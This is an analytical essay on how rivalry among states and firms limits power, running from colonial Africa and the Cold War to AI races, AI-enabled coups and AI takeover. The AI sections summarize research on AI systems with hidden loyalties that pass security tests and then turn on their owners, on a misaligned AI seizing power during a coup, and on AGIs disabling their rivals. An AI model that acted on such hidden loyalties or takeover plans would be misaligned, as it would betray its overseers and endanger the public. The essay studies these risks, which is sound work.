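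China's emperors often had no neighbour of comparable strength. Their most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, and early guns were of limited use against them. Wars were common in eighteenth-century India, but rulers there had more trouble raising taxes to pay for them.

Guns only partly explain European conquest. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, and Cortés had thousands of local allies when he took the Aztec capital. In most of Africa, Europeans held little beyond the coast until the late nineteenth century, by which time they also had steamboats and quinine. Publishers Weekly called Hoffman's answer "intriguing but not fully satisfying". But if he is even partly right, rivalry among European states made them more dangerous to everyone else, because the weapons they developed against one another also worked against people who had never been part of that rivalry.

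### The Berlin Conference

The rivals could also agree on how to divide what they took. Representatives of 14 states met in Berlin from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, they wanted to agree on free trade and shipping in the Congo basin, among other things. No African government took part, although the sultan of Zanzibar had asked to send a representative.

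*The Berlin Conference (1885)* reproduces the rules the signatories adopted for new claims on the African coast. Under Article 34, a state taking new territory had to notify the other signatories so that they could "make good any claims of their own". Article 35 required it to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and freedom of trade. These rules protected a European state from losing a claim without warning, but gave the people living on the land no right to object.

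European governments settled most of Africa's borders after the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, largely in separate treaties over the following decades. In 1890, for example, Britain forced Portugal to give up its hope of joining Angola to Mozambique across the land between them, and a treaty fixed the boundaries the next year. A stronger rival had sharply limited Portugal's power, but much of the disputed land, in what are now Zambia, Zimbabwe and Malawi, came under British control.

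The colonial powers also tried to slow the spread of their weapons. In the Brussels Act of 1890, they agreed to restrict imports of firearms into much of Africa. The agreement was mainly a measure against the slave trade, but the restrictions also made it harder for Africans to arm themselves against Europeans.

### Playing rivals off against each other

Ethiopia got the weapons anyway. In 1889 Italy claimed it as a protectorate and notified the other powers, as Article 34 required. The claim rested on the Italian version of a treaty whose Amharic version let the emperor, Menelik II, use Italian diplomats if he wished.

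Menelik had been collecting modern rifles for years, many of them from Italy, which had wanted his help against the previous emperor. France and Russia did not want Italy to dominate the region, and arms continued to reach Menelik through the French port of Djibouti. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, defeated an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. The imported rifles mattered because Menelik could also raise a huge army, feed it and persuade regional rulers to fight alongside him.

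In the Cold War, many governments that belonged to neither bloc got help from both. Soviet, West German and British engineers each helped India build a steelworks in the late 1950s. The United States offered Egypt money for the Aswan High Dam after Egypt had bought arms from the Soviet bloc. When the United States withdrew the offer in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which financed much of the dam.

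Rivalry between powerful states helps a third party if at least one of them would rather keep it independent than share in its conquest. Suppose two states could divide a territory worth 100, and conquering its half would cost each of them 10, leaving each with a gain of 40. If one of them could instead gain 35 by arming the inhabitants, trading with them and keeping its rival out, it would still prefer to divide the territory. But if the inhabitants already had enough rifles to raise the cost of conquest to 20 for each state, each would gain only 30 from division, and arming the inhabitants would be the better choice. People who can already put up some resistance are therefore more likely to find a foreign state willing to arm them.

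For rivalry to protect them, people also need a government that can bargain for them, a way to receive the technology, and the ability to use it without the supplier's permission. Menelik II of Ethiopia had all of these. Many smaller African states faced one European power at a time and bordered another power's colony on the other side.

A supplier's interests can change. In 1935 Britain and France wanted Italy's support against Germany. As Italy prepared to invade Ethiopia again, they stopped supplying arms to either side. The embargo hardly affected Italy, which made its own weapons, but it badly hurt Ethiopia. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa in May 1936.

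The superpowers' rivalry did little to protect countries that one of them already controlled. In 1956 the United States did not send troops to stop the Soviet army from crushing the Hungarian uprising, because doing so might have started a nuclear war. Rivalry could also prolong a civil war. The Soviet Union and the United States backed different sides in Angola, where fighting went on, with interruptions, from 1975 to 2002.

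### Equal abroad, unopposed at home

Rivals abroad may restrain what a government does to foreigners without limiting what it does to its own people. American nuclear weapons may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but they did not protect prisoners in Soviet labour camps, and Soviet nuclear weapons made it less likely that any foreign army would free them.

Even dictators have needed soldiers to shoot, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the power stations running. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but members of elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

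Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with advanced AI systems loyal only to him, and would then need few or no human supporters. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

Someone who does not already run the government could also try to seize power. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to himself. Military robots with this hidden loyalty might pass every security test, then turn on the government that bought them once the army had deployed them. Or a few people in an AI project could keep its most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade people and attack computers until the group was strong enough to take over.

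A government would first have to automate much of its army and administration, which would take time and give people a chance to object. Soldiers and officials could refuse to cooperate while the state still needed them. But competition with foreign rivals could make each step look necessary. If an enemy's drones react in a second and a human commander needs a minute, a general has a good reason to take the human out of the decision, even if nobody involved wants a coup.

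The protection that human soldiers give is also easy to overestimate. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding one of the Chinese armies ordered into Beijing, refused to lead it against the protesters, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in. Leaders who rely on people still have to worry about how many will refuse, whereas there may be no refusals if every unit runs copies of the same obedient AI system.

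The plotter would also be in danger if the AI was not really loyal to him. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and could not easily have people control it at the same time. This might deter a cautious plotter, but it would not protect the public much, since they could end up ruled by the AI instead.

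Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Using several suppliers would make it harder for one secret loyalty to capture the whole army. If each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having hidden one in its systems, an army with a single supplier has a 10% chance of being entirely compromised. If three suppliers each provide a third of the army, the chance that more than half of it is compromised falls to 2.8%, but the chance that at least some of it is compromised rises to 27%. The benefit also depends on the suppliers being independent, because three companies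 that build on the same AI model could all have the same hidden flaw.

A president would find it harder to seize power if he had competitors inside the country, such as a legislature, courts and an opposition with AI systems as capable as his own. But sharing a system more widely gives foreign spies and criminals more chances to steal it. A government that fears a foreign rival will be tempted to put all its best AI in one secret project, which would leave fewer people able to resist whoever controls the project.

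### Countries without frontier AI

The foreign countries at greatest risk may be those with no advanced AI industry. Anton Leicht's essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (*Asterisk*, 2026) considers what happens to them if AI keeps improving quickly and American companies make most of the profit. Americans who lose their jobs to AI could still vote for a government that taxes or regulates those companies. A German or Brazilian worker who loses a job to the same AI cannot vote in American elections, and his government has no leading AI company to tax.

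Foreign customers have usually been able to buy the best models, but Leicht doubts that this will last. Selling only to selected customers helps prevent misuse and copying, and makes scarce computing power go further. When Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, none of them were outside the United States. According to Leicht, the American government intervened when the company planned to expand access. He also describes a later executive order that gives the government exclusive use of new frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release.

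A delay of a month or two matters little for many purposes. A hospital that gets a better scheduling system in June instead of April has not lost much. But Leicht points out that in cybersecurity and financial trading, no fixed level of ability is enough, because what a defender needs depends on what the attacker has. He also fears that frequent short delays could add up if countries with early access use that access to develop better products.

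He expects these countries to keep growing richer in absolute terms while losing influence over those that have frontier AI. They might have better medicine and cheaper goods than today and still be unable to refuse a more powerful country's demands.

Competition between the United States and China gives countries that rely on American AI one source of protection. As long as Chinese companies publish capable models, a country that loses access to American AI can switch to models only a few months behind, much as Egypt turned to the Soviet Union when it lost American funding for its dam. Leicht thinks this option may disappear, because training is getting more expensive and some Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open models. He may be too pessimistic about the second point, since Chinese companies were still releasing leading open-weight models in September, but the countries that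 use those models don't decide whether the releases continue.

Some countries also supply things AI developers need, such as ASML's chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and chips from Taiwan. Others could offer land, electricity and money for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the AI that runs there. Leicht thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power that its companies had already paid for. New medicines and robots will need factories as well as designs, which gives Germany, Italy, Japan and India something to bargain with. Tourism and handmade goods may also hold their value, though a country would gain little leverage by threatening to withhold them.

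A country that owns a bottleneck may not be free to use it. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and those machines depend partly on American technology. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold them from the United States, but it also depends on the United States for much of its defence. Leicht accepts that no bottleneck lasts for ever, and sees the income from one as a way to gain time and invest in whatever becomes valuable next.

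He advises countries to seek access to American AI and use it widely, even if they become deeply dependent on it, and warns against shutting it out to protect domestic companies. South Korea and Taiwan protected some of their industries and then competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. A country that shuts itself off while AI speeds up growth elsewhere would fall further behind each year. With access alone, however, a country would depend on its supplier as the small state depends on another country's navy to keep its sea lanes open, and would have the AI it wants only until the supplier changed its mind. For more control, it needs either something the supplier cannot soon replace or a second supplier.

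### Limited for whom?

Competitors can put some people beyond an actor's power while leaving others fully subject to it, so whether they limit that power depends on which people are considered.

| Holder of the technology | Who had, or would have, some protection | Who had, or would have, little |
|---|---|---|
| European states in Africa, 1884–1914 | The other European states | Most African peoples |
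| Italy in 1896 | Ethiopia, which had its own army and foreign arms | The people of Eritrea, which remained an Italian colony |
| Ethiopia in the 1890s | European colonies on its borders | Peoples to the south, whom Menelik conquered with imported rifles |
| The two superpowers | Each other, their allies, and states such as India that could deal with both | Hungarians in 1956, and Angolans caught between rival armies |
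| A government with an automated army | Foreign states with comparable forces | Its own citizens, unless other institutions have capable AI too |
| The United States, if its lead in AI persists | China, and to a lesser extent countries that supply something it needs | Countries with nothing it needs and no other source of AI |

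## Races, bargains and mergers among equals

Two companies may both want to develop AI slowly and still develop it fast, because neither wants the other to finish first. Equal competitors can stop one another from dominating without any of them controlling what happens. They may race to a result that none of them wanted, strike a bargain, or hand power to a common authority.

### A race in which safety costs speed

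Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

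A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n when the team would have won anyway. These effects balance, and the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, when

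s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. When µ is 2 and e is 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. This table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
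|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the next team divided by e. With e at 1, a team that leads by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it took more care, the next team would gain by reducing its own safety to overtake it. A team with no lead takes no precautions, so exact equality is the most dangerous case.

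The pattern in the table has exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. When µ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

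The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another, whereas the firms in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) decide over time whether to keep going. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first.

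Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends on what the firms keep secret. A firm that knows a rival is nearly as capable has a reason to cut corners, but if it knows the rival has stopped, it has a reason to stop too. Secrecy might therefore calm a race in which nobody can make an agreement, but it makes an agreement to stop much harder to keep.

People seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. A company might behave differently because it could go bankrupt or kill people, but it would also have more to lose by coming second.

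Even careful competitors may cause a disaster by mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so.

### Outcomes that nobody controls

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower kind of failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one of his stories, companies hand their management over to AI because those that do can react faster than their competitors. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and their human directors no longer understand what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to stay alive.

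Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to much the same result whichever agents carry it out. If one company refused to automate, another would take its customers. The companies could prevent the outcome together, but by Dahl's measure each has almost no power over it, because the outcome is about as likely whatever that company does.

Suppose half of an industry keeps its human managers and grows by 5% a year, while the other half replaces them and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the firms with human managers make up only about 6% of the industry. But they are more than two and a half times as large as when they started, so their owners may be content. Their smaller share endangers them only if the automated firms can outbid them for land and energy, or get the law changed in their own favour.

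It is also unclear why AI systems that worked faithfully for their owners would let those owners die. A system that understood the danger could warn them and help them organise a response. Critch's story is most convincing if the systems serve the company's growth more than its owners, or if the owners know the danger but still can't agree on what to do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to governments and culture. It argues that these institutions have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. A state that gets its money from oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one that has to tax them, and a state that gets its money from automated companies might be able to do the same. People would lose influence gradually as institutions stopped needing them, without any AI system having to seize power. A country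 that held back from automating would risk falling behind its rivals.

People could use the influence they still have to change the rules before they lose it. Governments have sometimes changed rules despite strong commercial pressure. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although the companies making them competed all over the world. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so a company could not escape the limits simply by moving to one of them. The ability of manufacturers to develop substitutes also helped. A country asked to give up a faster economy or a stronger army would find it much harder to agree.

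### What equals can gain from a bargain

Two equals usually have something to trade if they are good at different things. Suppose one can produce 12 medicines or 6 robots in a year, and the other can produce 6 medicines or 12 robots. If each divides its time evenly, together they make 9 of each. If each makes only what it is best at and they trade, they have 12 of each between them. Actors with identical abilities gain less from trade, so they have less to lose by fighting.

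Equals can also gain by not fighting. Suppose two of them could go to war over a prize worth 100. Each would have a 50% chance of winning and would lose 15 in the fighting, so war would be worth 35 to each on average. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each side between 35 and 65.

If one side had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 65 to it and 5 to the other, and they could still agree on any division that gave the stronger side between 65 and 95. The bargaining range is 30 in both cases, so equality affects how the two sides would divide the total but not how much they would save together by avoiding a fight.

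Equal strength may still make agreement harder, because it is less obvious who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects to gain 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. When one side is clearly much stronger, the two are more likely to agree about what would happen in a war.

On the other hand, equals are better able to punish each other for breaking an agreement. In the argument against racing to AGI, a state gets 3 if neither side races, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose the two states face this choice in every period, and each values the next period at nine-tenths of the current one. A state that cheats gains 1 immediately. If its rival notices and races from then on, the cheating state loses 1 in every later period, which is worth 9 today, so both states have reason to keep the agreement without a higher authority to enforce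 it.

Whether cheating benefits a state depends on how soon its rival notices. It does if the cheating goes undetected for seven or more periods, but not for six or fewer. It also does if the state becomes unbeatable before the rival finds out, because no punishment will then follow. Verification therefore has to be accurate and fast enough to detect cheating before it produces a decisive advantage. An inspection every six months would be of little use if a state could gain that advantage in three months.

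The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider conflicts between advanced AI systems in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. They mostly assume that such systems would not bargain, and think private information and the commitment problem would both be obstacles. But they allow that a leader might keep a bargain if there was enough to gain from trade.

### Talks between the United States and China

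The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of AI while still competing over it. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips.

When they met in Washington later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a wider dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next meeting was due by November. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would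 count or what each side would have to disclose.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo expects a likely trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country.

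Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A follower that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept terms based on its present weakness, and a leader has little reason to offer equal terms before it has to.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds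 that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The incident channel is probably an easier promise to keep than human control of weapons. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, both governments would benefit if China knew it was an accident. Keeping people in charge of weapons may slow a country down in battle, and its enemy can't easily tell whether a person or a machine ordered a strike. Even an honest government would have to decide whether an officer who approves a machine's choice in one second is really in charge.

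Neither agreement limits how powerful either country's AI may become. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the United States had tightened its chip rules only three days before the Shenzhen meeting. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks.

### Handing power to a common authority

Competitors who can't trust one another's promises may do better to merge. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge because fewer teams usually mean a safer race, and a single team would have no one to race. In the table, when enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

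If all the most powerful actors merged, they could form a singleton without conquest. Bostrom suggests in *What is a Singleton?* that this would continue a long trend of human societies growing from bands into chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. The recent record is more mixed. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up.

States have sometimes pooled control of one dangerous industry and kept their other powers. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that France and Germany could not secretly arm against each other. All six countries kept their own governments, so the authority was far from a singleton. A common authority over AI might be harder to confine to one industry, because whoever controlled the best AI could use it for almost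 anything.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it. The project would have to decide whose instructions its AI followed, and would probably choose its own governing board. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The project itself would then decide whether to give power back to others. Forethought is not sure that this will happen and holds its recommendations only weakly.

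A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has much more force and could take it over. Other countries could still resist a project run by one government, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment unless they got a copy of the AI. An alliance would be harder to resist because it would have more military power and might include every country needed to make the chips.

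Forethought nevertheless prefers an alliance of democracies, because its members could oppose any member that became authoritarian. The alliance would have fewer outside competitors able to restrain it, so limits on its power would depend heavily on its members restraining one another.

The voting rules would then matter as much as military strength does now. Forethought recommends giving each country a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country might gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. Fixed shares would avoid both problems but could become very unfair as populations changed.

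A share of the votes is also different from a share of control. Suppose three countries have 49%, 26% and 25% of the votes, and a simple majority decides. Any two can outvote the third, so the largest has no more say than the smallest. If the largest had 51%, it could decide everything alone. If decisions required two-thirds of the votes, the country with 49% could block anything the others wanted, but would need the support of one of them to pass its own proposals.

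Forethought wants the first arrangement to expire after a fixed number of years, as the original agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did, so that members can design something better later. A country with a controlling share might refuse to give it up at the deadline. Members would have the best chance of enforcing the deadline if none of them could run the AI without the others.

Countries outside the alliance would be worse off. Forethought recommends giving them major benefits and believable assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the AI or attack. But it is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. An alliance without China might settle the competition among its members while making the rivalry with China more dangerous.

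### One centre of power or many

A singleton could end races, enforce agreements and prevent wars between states. It could also be a permanent tyranny, and if an AI with the wrong goals were in charge, nobody could correct the mistake. People in a world with many AI systems could learn from one system's failure and build the next one better. If defence were strong enough, the other systems could contain one that went wrong, much as most societies contain their criminals.

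Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of having values compatible with humanity's. If one system takes over the world, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If there are many systems, about 10% of them will be friendly, and people might survive in a coalition with those systems. The two philosophers therefore tentatively prefer a world with many powers.

This assumes that the systems' values are independent. If 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all 20 use the same flawed method, they may fail together. A friendly minority may also be too weak to protect anyone. In a contest with a decisiveness of 2, a friendly bloc with 10% of the total strength would beat the other 90% about once in 80 attempts, although its opponents might not all fight on the same side.

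Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also die as bystanders in a long conflict between AI systems. Even without a war, systems that put all their resources into growth might displace those that used some to look after people. The defences that stop a dangerous AI from taking over would also stop a friendly one from disarming its dangerous rivals.

If a follower is only a few weeks behind, the leader has little time to take over the world before the follower catches up. But in the race model, the closer the competition, the less either side can devote to safety without falling behind. Whether to help followers catch up therefore depends on whether a leader that controls its AI seems more dangerous than a leader that fails to control it.

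### Whether equals stay equal

A world with many powers might last for centuries, or might be a short stage on the way to a singleton. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out when the first AGI could disable a rival before it had a defence. If AT is the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, DT is the time the follower needs to prepare a defence, and LT is the lag between them, the leader succeeds when

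AT < LT + DT

Being nearly equal to a rival protects a follower only if it can prepare a defence faster than the rival can prepare an attack. Suppose an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes five. A follower that starts two days late has its defence ready on day seven and survives, but one that starts 30 days late does not. If the defence takes 15 days, even a follower that starts an hour late is too slow.

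More competitors make a takeover harder, because the leader has to defeat them all. If it has an independent 90% chance of defeating each one, its chance of defeating all of them is 59% with five competitors and 35% with ten. Its chances would be much better if they all ran the same software and one attack worked on every copy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, since a rival that is secretly ahead might attack it while it prepares.

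The model has only one round and assumes that a completed defence protects its owner permanently. Real competitors would have to keep improving their defences as attacks changed. In Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, rivals can coexist only if additional fighting brings strongly diminishing returns. In Sytsma's model of competing economies, a small lead can grow without any fighting. A coalition might stop the leader in either case, if its members noticed the growing gap early enough and trusted one another.

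If there were a 2% chance each year that one actor gained permanent control, perhaps through a sudden discovery or a successful surprise attack, the chance that many powers still existed after a century would be about 13%, and it would keep falling. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent threats to its own supremacy, so a world that has become one may never change back. On this reasoning, even a balance that looks secure in any given year will eventually end.

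But the yearly risk need not stay the same. If it halves every ten years, the chance that many powers last indefinitely is about 67%. The risk might fall if progress slowed as technology approached its limits, or if defence became much easier than attack. Competitors could also reduce it by agreement, for example by letting inspectors look for preparations for a surprise attack. The inspectors would need enough authority to be useful, but not so much that they could seize power.
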